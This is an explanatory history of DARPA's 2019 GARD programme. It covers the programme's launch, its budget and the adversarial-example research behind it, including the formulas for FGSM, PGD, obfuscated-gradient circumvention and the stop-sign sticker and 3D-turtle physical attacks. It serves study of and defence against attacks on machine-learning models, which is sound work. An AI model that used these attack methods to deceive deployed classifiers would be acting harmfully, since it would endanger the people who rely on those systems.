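# Why DARPA launched GARD in 2019: the announcement and the case for robust machine learning

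## The 2019 launch, the AI Next campaign and the military reasons given

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a four-year basic research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency. DARPA opened it to proposals in February 2019. The aim was to find general ways to protect machine-learning systems against inputs that an attacker has crafted to cause errors.

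DARPA was founded in 1958 and mostly pays others to do research. According to slides by Highnam (2018), then its deputy director, the agency's budget request for fiscal 2019 was $3.4 billion, with 67% of its money going to industry and 17% to universities. For GARD, as usual, DARPA described a problem and outside teams bid to work on it.

Machine learning (ML) is software that finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a set of labels. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, usually while a person still reads it correctly. The alteration is called a perturbation. DARPA prefers a broader term, "deception attack". *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the document that invited proposals,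 uses it to mean inducing incorrect behaviour in an ML system by manipulating its inputs. That covers inference-time attacks, which target a trained model, and data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the examples from which the model learns.

### From the first notice to the call for proposals

DARPA made the programme public over about three weeks. On 24 January 2019 it published a notice of a Proposers Day, a briefing for would-be bidders. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) correctly reported that the formal call for proposals would follow the briefing, while Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI* (2019) mistakenly called the notice a solicitation. DARPA held the briefing in Arlington, Virginia, on 6 February and put out a press release the same day. On 12 February it issued the formal call, a broad agency announcement (BAA),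 which is the document a US agency uses to invite research proposals and set their terms.

The January notice and the BAA share a sentence in which DARPA described the field as "increasingly pessimistic" and suspected that defences might be much harder to develop than attacks. In January, as Route Fifty reported, DARPA also suggested that bidders might look for ideas in immune systems, game theory or AI strategy. By 12 February it had ruled out game theory and AI strategy as subjects in their own right, and would accept methods from them only where a bidder could show that they helped with deception attacks.

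Bidders had until 26 February to send abstracts and until 11 April to send full proposals, and DARPA told them to assume a start date of 1 December 2019 when working out their costs. In early March, Osborn (2019) also reported on the defence site Warrior Maven that DARPA planned to launch the programme formally by December. The February 2019 launch therefore opened a competition for funding, and the research came later.

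### Siegelmann's case, and two neighbouring programmes

Hava Siegelmann, a University of Massachusetts computer scientist who was managing the programme for DARPA, argued for it publicly in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She said that researchers had concentrated for a decade on making machine learning practical and efficient. They had succeeded, and organisations had quickly adopted the results, but "we've rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities inherent in ML platforms". Methods of attack were still "in their infancy", but she warned that they could cause "chaos" once they matured and machine learning was part of critical infrastructure, so the time to develop defences was now. DARPA gave the example of an altered stop sign that a model read as a 45 mph speed limit.

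Siegelmann presented this as a forecast. Her charge of neglect was somewhat too broad, though. Six days later, DARPA wrote in the BAA that researchers had already proposed dozens of attacks and defences, and it described the research field as "rapidly proliferating". Researchers still lacked a defence that held up against attacks it had not been designed for, and this is the stronger part of the argument. Siegelmann therefore wanted defences that would cover the many possible attacks in a given situation. She compared them to the immune system, which fights off an infection and then remembers it.

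The press release was less precise than the BAA in other ways. In the release, DARPA described recently discovered attacks as applicable to "virtually any ML application", but in the BAA it acknowledged that deception attacks had so far focused on classifiers and that most of the work concerned still images. Siegelmann also wanted machine learning to be "incapable of being deceived", whereas in the BAA DARPA requested research that would "significantly improve" robustness. Siegelmann's goal is closer to the word "guaranteeing" in the programme's name, but a four-year programme could more plausibly meet the goal in the BAA.

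The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which does for the US intelligence agencies roughly what DARPA does for the military, had two related programmes under way too. According to Nextgov, TrojAI was meant to detect when someone had corrupted a system's training data, and SAILS was meant to keep enemies from working out how a system had been trained. IARPA scheduled a proposers day for both on 26 February, the day GARD abstracts were due.

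TrojAI overlapped with GARD because both covered poisoning. SAILS did not overlap with GARD, because DARPA excluded data theft, privacy and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a finished model) from GARD's scope. Nextgov's article, however, describes "inference attacks" as a way to find out what data went into a model, and presents them as part of GARD's problem. In the BAA, an inference-time attack is one that makes a trained model give the wrong answer. A reader who knew GARD only from the press could easily have thought it was also a privacy programme.

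### Where GARD sat in AI Next

On 7 September 2018, five months before the GARD notice, DARPA's director, Steven Walker, announced a much larger effort called "AI Next" at a symposium for the agency's sixtieth anniversary. DARPA (2018) described it as a multi-year investment of more than $2 billion in new and existing programmes, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quoted Walker as saying "almost $2 billion" over five years. Much of the money was for work already in progress. DARPA's *AI Next*, a later summary, describes a portfolio of about 50 programmes and marks the campaign as complete.

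DARPA explained the campaign by dividing the development of AI into three "waves". In the first, which began in the 1960s, programmers wrote expert knowledge into software as rules; tax preparation software is the agency's standard example. The second, from the 1990s onwards, is machine learning, in which systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. In the third, which had not yet arrived in 2018, machines would be capable of "contextual reasoning", meaning they could recognise a new situation, adapt to it and explain themselves.

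GARD belongs to the second wave. It was meant to fix technology that people were already using, while most of the publicity was about the third wave. In the title of its release, DARPA promised the "next wave" of AI. The agency wrote that machine learning needed good data, failed to adapt, offered limited performance guarantees and couldn't explain its results. It did not list deliberate deception among these shortcomings, although further down it included "security and resiliency" among the areas that the campaign might explore.

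Air & Space Forces Magazine reported three "strategic charges" from Walker's speech: to pursue contextual reasoning, to apply existing AI to security problems, and to study the inner workings of current AI, partly to allow the "robust performance guarantee essential for military and safety critical systems". Walker also promised that DARPA would take on problems that were too risky, or offered too little return, for industry to tackle in the short term, a description that fits a general defence against deception fairly well.

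On its campaign page, DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*, the agency divided the technical work into five areas.

| Area | What DARPA placed under it |
|---|---|
| New Capabilities | Applying AI across DARPA projects; automating slow processes such as the accreditation of military software |
| Robust AI | Understanding how AI systems fail |
| Adversarial AI | Altered inputs, corrupted training data, cyber attacks on the software |
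| High Performance AI | Faster hardware that uses less power; less need for labelled data |
| Next Generation AI | Systems that explain their actions and reason with common sense |

Two of these relate to GARD. Under "Robust AI", DARPA acknowledged that the failure modes of AI are "poorly understood" and said its own success was "essential" for the Defense Department to deploy AI, particularly at the "tactical edge", meaning with the forces closest to the fighting. Under "Adversarial AI", it wrote that changes "that would never fool a human" can easily deceive ML systems, that an attacker can corrupt their training data, and that the software is open to cyber attack. DARPA wanted to address these problems "at scale" as more systems containing AI went into operation.

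GARD matches the first two parts of the "Adversarial AI" text almost exactly but leaves out the third, because DARPA excluded ordinary cybersecurity from the programme. The connection is inferred from this similarity, since the campaign page does not mention GARD and the GARD press release does not mention AI Next. The nearest thing to a direct link is in slides from October 2018, where Highnam promised several calls for new programmes within twelve months and listed adversarial AI among their subjects. GARD's call came four months later.

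### The budget trail

GARD appears in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) for basic research, which the agency prepared in March 2019 to support its request to Congress. The entry lists $6.1 million for fiscal 2019, $17.244 million for fiscal 2020 and nothing for 2018. By Walker's figures, AI Next was worth roughly $400 million a year, so GARD's 2020 funding would have been about 4% of that.

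The first year's task was to identify causes of vulnerability and develop ways to measure robustness. Defences and a testbed were to follow in 2020. Outside teams could hardly have done the first year's work in fiscal 2019, because the US fiscal year ends in September and the BAA assumed a start in December 2019.

DARPA described GARD in this entry as "expanding on technical challenges encountered in the Lifelong Learning Machines program". Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), which DARPA announced in 2017, sought systems that keep learning while they operate, without forgetting what they already know. An ordinary model stops learning before deployment. Siegelmann told Osborn in an interview about both programmes that if such a model then encounters something new that "is different enough, the system may fail".

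DARPA did not specify which challenges it had in mind, but two seem likely. An attacker could exploit a model's failures on unfamiliar inputs, or mistrain a model that keeps learning in the field. The second has some support in the press release, where DARPA said that GARD would also seek to address ML capable of "adapting during its lifetime".

The last sentence of the budget entry refers to techniques developed "under RAIAD", an acronym that the entry does not explain. The letters would fit "Robust AI against Deception", but that is only a guess. The programme probably had an earlier name, and somebody missed one instance when changing it.

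DARPA's budget documents offer some evidence of when it conceived GARD. The previous year's list for the same budget project, published in February 2018 in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) for basic research, has no entry for GARD under either name. It does include Machine Common Sense, another programme due to begin in fiscal 2019, at $6.2 million, so DARPA was already listing new starts for that year. L2M appears with $16.1 million for 2018, after which DARPA moved it to a different project.

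Some people at DARPA were already thinking about deception in February 2018. That month's justification for applied research, also titled DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), has an entry called "Adversarial AI for RF" (radio frequency), with $9 million for fiscal 2019. Its purpose was to protect military AI from "adversary attempts to elicit an erroneous response (spoofing)", particularly in electronic warfare. This is GARD's problem in a specifically military setting. A year later, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) for applied research no longer listed the entry under the same project. GARD may not be its successor, since neither programme's entry mentions the other and DARPA may have renamed the radio work or moved it.

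These documents indicate only that the concern goes back to at least February 2018, and that GARD probably took shape as a separate programme between then and January 2019. Even that range is uncertain, because DARPA's budget has other lines and an idea can circulate in an agency for some time before it gets its own budget line.

### The military reasons

DARPA gave different reasons to different audiences. It gave the most direct one in its budget entry, where it told Congress that the new techniques would be "essential if the DoD is to rely on ML systems in contested environments", meaning environments where an enemy is actively trying to interfere. The reasoning is sound and does not depend on any particular weapon. In ordinary use, an engineer can ignore an input that fools a model if it is rare enough. An enemy can produce that input on purpose, every time, as DARPA pointed out in the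 BAA when explaining why GARD would not deal with random noise. Good average accuracy therefore gives a military user little assurance that a model will work under attack.

Highnam (2019) emphasised reliability in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his statement to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 12 March. The statement repeated the campaign page's text on both "Robust AI" and "Adversarial AI" nearly word for word, including the line about reliable performance at the tactical edge. That line supports GARD only indirectly, because it comes from the passage on poorly understood failures, which can happen with no enemy present. Highnam named L2M, Machine Common Sense and a programme on explainable AI, but did not mention GARD, although the BAA was already a month old. His summary of the campaign is more useful for GARD, because it lists "robust foundations for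 second wave technologies" as a key area.

The reasons DARPA gave the general public were largely civilian. In the press release, Siegelmann spoke of "our most critical infrastructure", and the example was a car. In the interview with Osborn, Siegelmann came closer to a security case, describing an attacker who tricks an AI system into opening a door or allowing access to a protected network.

None of these documents cites an actual attack on a military system. The budget entry refers to deception attacks that have "emerged" and become "sophisticated and varied", but names no incident. The examples of the door, the protected network and the car speeding through a junction were all hypothetical. The Defense Department would have had good reason to keep a successful attack on one of its systems out of public documents, so the absence of one here proves little about whether any had happened.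 Without a cited attack, the public case relied on published research and a judgement about where that research was heading. DARPA also kept military systems and datasets out of the research itself, even though it justified the programme on military grounds.

On 12 February 2019, the day of the BAA, the Department of Defense released an unclassified summary of its AI strategy. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence*, the department had adopted the strategy the previous summer, which would put it before both AI Next and GARD. C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon's new AI strategy means for cybersecurity* (2019) quoted the department's commitment to fund research into AI systems that have a lower risk of accidents and are "more resilient, including to hacking and adversarial spoofing". This commitment put the whole department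 behind the kind of work that DARPA was about to fund, and it treated deception as a safety problem alongside accidents. It adds little to the reasons for GARD that DARPA had already given Congress and the public, and the passage cites no attack either.

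## Altered pixels and the defences that failed

The published research behind the case for GARD was mostly about small changes to digital images. In the BAA, DARPA linked the field's pessimism to an "arms race" in which each new defence met an improved attack. It added that recent theory suggested attacks on deep neural networks were inevitable. The only defence it named in the technical part was the "Madry defense", which GARD was to use as a baseline. Any other link between a particular paper and the programme is inferred from how closely the two match.

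### The first altered images

A neural network is a model made of layers of simple arithmetic units, and training adjusts the numbers, called weights, that connect them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked how little they had to change an image before a network gave it a wrong label. They treated the image x as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

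minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f is the classifier and ‖r‖₂ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for label l, which falls as the network favours that label. They searched for a weighting that gave a small change that still made the network assign label l.

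They tried this on networks trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits; on AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs; and on a network with about a billion weights, trained on some 10 million YouTube images. For every image they tried, on every network, they found a misclassified copy that was hard to tell from the original. In their examples, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image.

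Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. A classifier still got 51% of digits right when the noise was so strong that people could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. This supports DARPA's reason for leaving random noise out of GARD.

They also found that adversarial examples made for one network can fool another, a property called transfer. Between two small MNIST networks of different sizes, examples transferred 20.3% of the time in one direction and 6.6% in the other, while stronger random noise caused no errors in either network. They then trained two networks on separate halves of the data. Examples made for the first network with the smallest possible changes caused a 5.9% error rate on the second, not much more than the 2.4% from random noise, but enlarging the changes by more than half raised the error rate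 to 43%.

An attacker who cannot see the target would probably accept that drawback. DARPA called these attacks "blind" or "transfer" attacks and pointed out that they defeat any defence that relies only on hiding the model.

In a less famous part of the paper, which is closer to the "guaranteeing" in GARD's name, Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each main layer of AlexNet could magnify a change to its input. A small product of these limits would guarantee that no small change to an image could flip its label. For AlexNet's eight layers the product is about 790,000, which is too large to guarantee this but does not prove that attacks exist.

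### Many small changes, one large effect

Szegedy's group had speculated that adversarial examples sat in rare "pockets" scattered among ordinary images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for a simpler explanation, that the models were too linear. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker can change each value by at most ε, the best attack raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. These small changes therefore add up to a larger effect in a larger image.

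A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. If the weights average 0.01 in size and the attacker changes each value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. That is enough to move a probability from 5% to 95% in a model that converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic function. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out and, assuming all the weights were the same size, the score would typically shift by about 0.015.

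Deep networks aren't linear, but their designers build them largely from parts that behave in a nearly linear way, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and his co-authors therefore applied the same trick to the network's loss J, which measures how wrong its answer is:

altered image = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The symbol θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, gives the direction to move each pixel value to increase the loss. This method, called the fast gradient sign method, needs one gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 method needed a repeated search.

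On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the method produced an error rate of 99.9% on a simple linear classifier and 89.4% on a "maxout" neural network, which gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, another maxout network got 87.15% wrong at ε = 0.1. Some of these changes were visible. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink and that people can still read the digits. They used a single ImageNet photograph to show a change too small to see.

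Their account also helps to explain transfer. If the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, and models trained for the same task learn similar weights, then one change should work on several models. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both made a mistake, the two chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For a deliberately non-linear model the figure was 54.3%. They acknowledged that linearity did not account for every shared mistake.

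### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with fresh fast-gradient examples throughout training, and the maxout network's error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they tested the defence against the same one-step attack they had used in training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, later found that networks trained this way with large pixel changes had no robustness against an attack that takes many smaller steps.

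They started from a definition of what a robust model should do:

choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and L is the loss. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most for each image, and in the outer part the defender looks for weights that keep the loss low even then. For the attacker's part they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and moves the image back inside the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

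A model that solved this problem well would resist every attack within the limit, whatever its method. That matches DARPA's description of a promising defence "based on a principled definition of robust ML". But nobody can be sure that PGD finds the worst change. For five images from each dataset, Mądry's team restarted it from 100,000 random points and found that the resulting losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but they could not rule out rare, worse cases, so their guarantee was experimental.

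"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reported results on two image datasets. On MNIST, its network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly. It classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the whole model and could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The paper called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" but concluded that robust deep learning "may be within current reach", so the pessimism that DARPA reported was not universal.

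DARPA complained that the defence was slow to train. Mądry's team ran seven attack steps on each CIFAR-10 image before each update of the weights, which made training roughly eight times as much work. DARPA's more serious complaint was that the defence protected only against changes measured in one predetermined way. Mądry's team had limited the largest change to any single value, a measure called the max norm. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the changes passed the 0.3 limit used in training. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), researchers retrained the MNIST model with limits of up to 1.0 but had no success above 0.3. That failure proves little, because an attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can turn any image plain grey.

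The complaint was essentially right but slightly too absolute. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST model was also considerably resistant to changes measured by straight-line distance.

### Nine defences put to the test

The best evidence for an arms race came a year before the BAA. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference. The developers of each defence had argued that it withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they deprived the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

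A defence can do this by including a step that has no usable gradient, by adding randomness, or by running so many calculations in sequence that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. Athalye's team found a way around each. When a defence cleaned up the image before classifying it, they ran the real cleaning step forwards but calculated the gradient as if that step had left the image unchanged. This gradient was only approximate, but it was good enough over many steps. When a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For long chains of calculation, they used the same kind of approximation or rewrote the problem in different variables.

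| Defence | How it works | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Recodes each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
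| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects suspect inputs by their distance from neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Does the same with another kind of generative model | MNIST | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made on an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

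The first seven rows are the defences with obfuscated gradients. The permitted changes varied, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Cascade training's 15% was close to what its developers had reported, but PixelDefend's result was well below the 46% its developers had reported. Random resizing's developers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues carried it out. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training fell from a reported 80% to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training alone.

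This fits DARPA's account of defences falling to improved attacks. Athalye's team also argued that such failures should be expected, because an attacker needs only one method that works while a defender has to show that none does. But many of these defences failed because their developers had not attacked them hard enough, so the results are partly evidence of poor testing. The attacks also did not defeat the Madry defence, and Athalye's team had excluded two other defences that came with mathematical proofs.

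It also does not support DARPA's claim that attacks were becoming stronger while needing "progressively less knowledge" of the target. Athalye's team assumed full knowledge of each model and its defence. Transfer attacks need much less knowledge, but they were weaker against the best defence available. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 64.2% of images correctly when the attack was built on a separately trained copy, compared with 45.8% under a direct attack.

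### Whether attacks are inevitable

DARPA did not name the "recent theoretical research" that suggested adversarial examples were inevitable. The closest match is *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). Its acknowledgements list funding from L2M, the DARPA programme from which GARD grew, so the agency could easily have known the work. Other theorists published related results that year, and DARPA may have meant those too.

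They treated an image with n values as a point in an n-dimensional cube, and a classifier as something that divides the cube into regions, one for each label. Take a class whose region fills no more than half the cube, and draw an image at random from that class. Then, with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

the classifier either gets the image wrong already or can be made to by a change of length ε or less. U measures how concentrated the class is. It equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, and the theorem requires it to be finite. The proof uses a fact about high-dimensional geometry: if a set fills half the cube, almost every other point lies close to it. The regions for the other labels together fill at least half, so almost every point is close to a wrong label.

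With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.97%. For a 224-by-224 colour image the cube's diagonal is 388, so a change of length 1 is tiny. But a class with U = 1 would consist of pure static, and real photographs are much more concentrated. Suppose that each of the 150,528 values in a class is spread evenly over half of its possible range. U is then 2 to the power of 150,528, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 129. A change that large alters the values by about a third of the full brightness range, which anyone would notice.

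The theorem's generality is another reason to doubt that it makes invisible attacks unavoidable. It applies to every classifier, including a person sorting photographs. People label most photographs correctly, and an imperceptible change by definition does not affect their answer. So for images like these, the theorem cannot imply that imperceptible changes must cause errors in every classifier.

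Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that their result for the cube is especially weak for the max norm, the measure Mądry's team had used, and showed that it could not be improved much in that case. They also described ways a model might still resist attack. It could decline to label strange inputs, though an attacker could then push ordinary images into the "don't know" category. Adversarial examples might also exist but be too hard to compute.

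"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" rejected the idea that large images are vulnerable simply because they have more pixels. If every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a block of identical pixels, the length of the change needed to fool all possible classifiers grows in proportion to the image's width. Ordinary training did produce weaker models on the enlarged digits, but the paper attributed this to the training. The complexity of the images mattered more. CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than MNIST digits enlarged to about the same number of values.

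They concluded that the question of inevitability was "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. DARPA's use of "suggests" was fair, but the agency tied the problem to deep neural networks. If DARPA had this theorem in mind, that was misleading, because switching to another type of model would not avoid the limit.

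### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Robustness to small changes has improved a good deal since 2019 but is still far from complete. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run *RobustBench*, a public benchmark that tests models with a standard set of attacks and accepts better attacks from outsiders. They generally exclude defences that use randomness, lack useful gradients or contain an optimisation loop, which are much the same tricks that Athalye's team had exposed.

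In their model tables as of May 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model, from 2024, gets 93.68% of unaltered images right and 73.71% under attack, with changes of up to 8/255. An attacker can still make it fail on about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. On the same test, an ordinary adversarially trained model released in October 2019 scores 49.25%, and the best model from that year, which had extra unlabelled training data, scores 59.53%. On ImageNet, with a limit of only 4/255, the best robust score has risen from 29.22% for a 2019 model to 59.68%. Models without a defence score zero on both tests.

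DARPA's complaint about defences tied to one measure has also held up to some extent. In a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an undefended model correctly classified 74.4% of heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images, while three adversarially trained models correctly classified between 22% and 38.8%. Fog is an extreme case, and adversarial training helps with such corruptions on average.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, wrote that robustness to small perturbations remains "largely unsolved", even though they regard it as a "toy" problem. One of them is Nicholas Carlini, who had helped to break the 2018 defences. They mainly argue that the field has moved on to large language models, where the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. With images, a researcher can state the limit on the attacker, count the wrong labels and use gradients to search for the worst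 case. With a language model, the attacker can type anything, and there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. Text also comes in separate units that cannot be changed slightly, as a pixel can, so automatic searches work poorly and people still find the strongest attacks by hand. Adversarial training needs a computer to produce near-worst-case attacks throughout training, so language models lack much of what made the method work on images.

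## The altered stop sign and other physical attacks

In the pixel experiments, the attacker set the exact pixel values the model received. A physical attack changes a real object or scene before a sensor records it, so the attacker cannot set those values exactly. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, cameras add noise, and the light changes. As a car approaches a sign, the sign grows and tilts in the picture, so one pattern has to fool the model in many images. The attacker cannot alter the background, and a change too faint for the camera to pick up has no effect.

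In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used the fast gradient sign method to alter ImageNet photographs, changing pixel values by up to 16 steps on the 255-step scale. They printed the images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped results to a standard classifier, Inception v3. The classifier got 36.3% of the altered files right and 36.4% of the photographs of their printouts, so printing and photographing the images barely weakened the attack.

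A subtler attack, which refined each image in many small steps, fooled the classifier much more often with the image files but much less often with photographs of the printouts. The classifier got only 1% of the files right, but 60% of the photographs, compared with 71.1% for photographs of the unaltered images. Kurakin and colleagues, whose method didn't account for the camera, suggested that printing and photography destroy finer changes more easily. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images, but calculated each change from the model's outputs for photographs of the printouts. Changes no larger than Kurakin's often reduced accuracy to zero.

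### The objection from moving cameras

Kurakin's team had pointed the phone more or less straight at each page. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that such attacks would fail against a moving car. A pattern works best at a particular scale, so an approaching car might misread a sign briefly but would read it correctly in most frames. The car would still stop if it took a running majority vote over the frames.

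They tested this with YOLO, a model that finds objects in a scene as well as labelling them. They printed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, the most effective attack reduced the detection rate from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, the rates were 28% for unaltered signs and 27% for altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. They then drove a car with a camera on its windscreen towards larger printed signs. YOLO rarely made a mistake, although it labelled one altered sign a sports ball for two frames.

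The figures from 1.5 metres are weak evidence, because the detector missed most of the ordinary signs too. One attack, which Lu and colleagues built against a sign classifier, became more effective with distance. The larger problem is that they calculated every attack for a single fixed image. They recognised this and asked whether anyone could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

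### The stop-sign experiment

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, answered by building the changing view into the calculation. They photographed stop signs from different distances and angles and in different light, and added artificial changes in brightness and cropping. Then they looked for one set of stickers that would work on average across all these images:

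choose δ to minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + the average over images xᵢ of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*)

Here δ is the pattern and M is a mask that confines it to chosen parts of the sign. The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets that term's weight. NPS, the "non-printability score", penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Tᵢ turns and resizes the stickers to match the sign in each photograph. J is the classifier's loss for the label the attacker wants, y\*.

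The researchers chose the mask in two steps. First they let the pattern cover the whole sign but added a penalty that pushed most of the changes to zero, which revealed where the classifier was most sensitive. Then they placed sticker shapes over those areas and recalculated the colours. They made the stickers look like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

The team trained both classifiers it attacked. LISA-CNN was a small network that learned to recognize 17 common American signs from the public LISA dataset and got 91% of its test images right. GTSRB-CNN learned from a German dataset in which the team had replaced the stop signs with American ones, and it scored 95.7%.

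For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the moving tests, they fixed a smartphone to a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 mph. They then took every tenth frame and cropped it to the sign. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the specific wrong label they had chosen.

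| Change to the stop sign | Classifier and chosen label | Stationary camera | Moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster with faint changes, covering the sign | LISA-CNN, 45 mph limit | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | LISA-CNN, 45 mph limit | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN, 45 mph limit | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN, speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

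These results answer Lu's objection for classifiers. A majority vote over the sampled frames would have favoured the attacker in all three moving tests. But LISA-CNN sometimes chose the wrong label by a narrow margin. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, it gave the sign with abstract stickers a 37% probability of being a 45 mph speed limit sign and 31% of being a stop sign. The graffiti stickers failed in five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign.

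### DARPA's version

In its press release, DARPA described "a commonly cited example" in which "ML used by a self-driving car was tricked" into reading a stop sign as a 45 mph limit. It did not name a source, but the details match the LISA-CNN result. DARPA correctly described the sign, the wrong label and the fact that a person could still read the sign, but the car was not self-driving. A person drove it with a phone on board, and the car's own software was not involved. As far as the paper reports, no vehicle used either classifier.

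The experiment also made the attacker's job easier. Eykholt and colleagues had full knowledge of each classifier and left open the question of attacks without it. They also cropped every image by hand, so the classifier never had to find the sign. When they used partly random crops that kept most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers produced the attacker's chosen label an average of 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN.

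DARPA also said that in a real attack the car "would accelerate through the stop sign". The experiment did not test this, because it had no detector, map or control system that could have caught or repeated the error. Such loose wording was common at the time. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), an academic review, says that the altered sign can confuse "an autonomous vehicle from any distance and viewpoint", an even broader claim than DARPA's. A reader of the press release would have thought that someone had already fooled a self-driving car, though the need for research does not depend on that mistake.

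### The 3D-printed turtle

A flat sign only has to work from the front. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made solid objects that fooled a classifier from almost any side. Their method, called Expectation Over Transformation, also averages over many views, but it generates all of them by computer:

choose x′ to maximise the average over t of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖ ]

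Here x is the original surface colouring, x′ is the altered one, and y is the wrong label the attacker wants. Each t is a random view, with its own rotation, lighting, background, camera noise and printing error. The first part rewards views that the classifier labels y. The second part penalises visible differences, measured in LAB, a colour system in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive.

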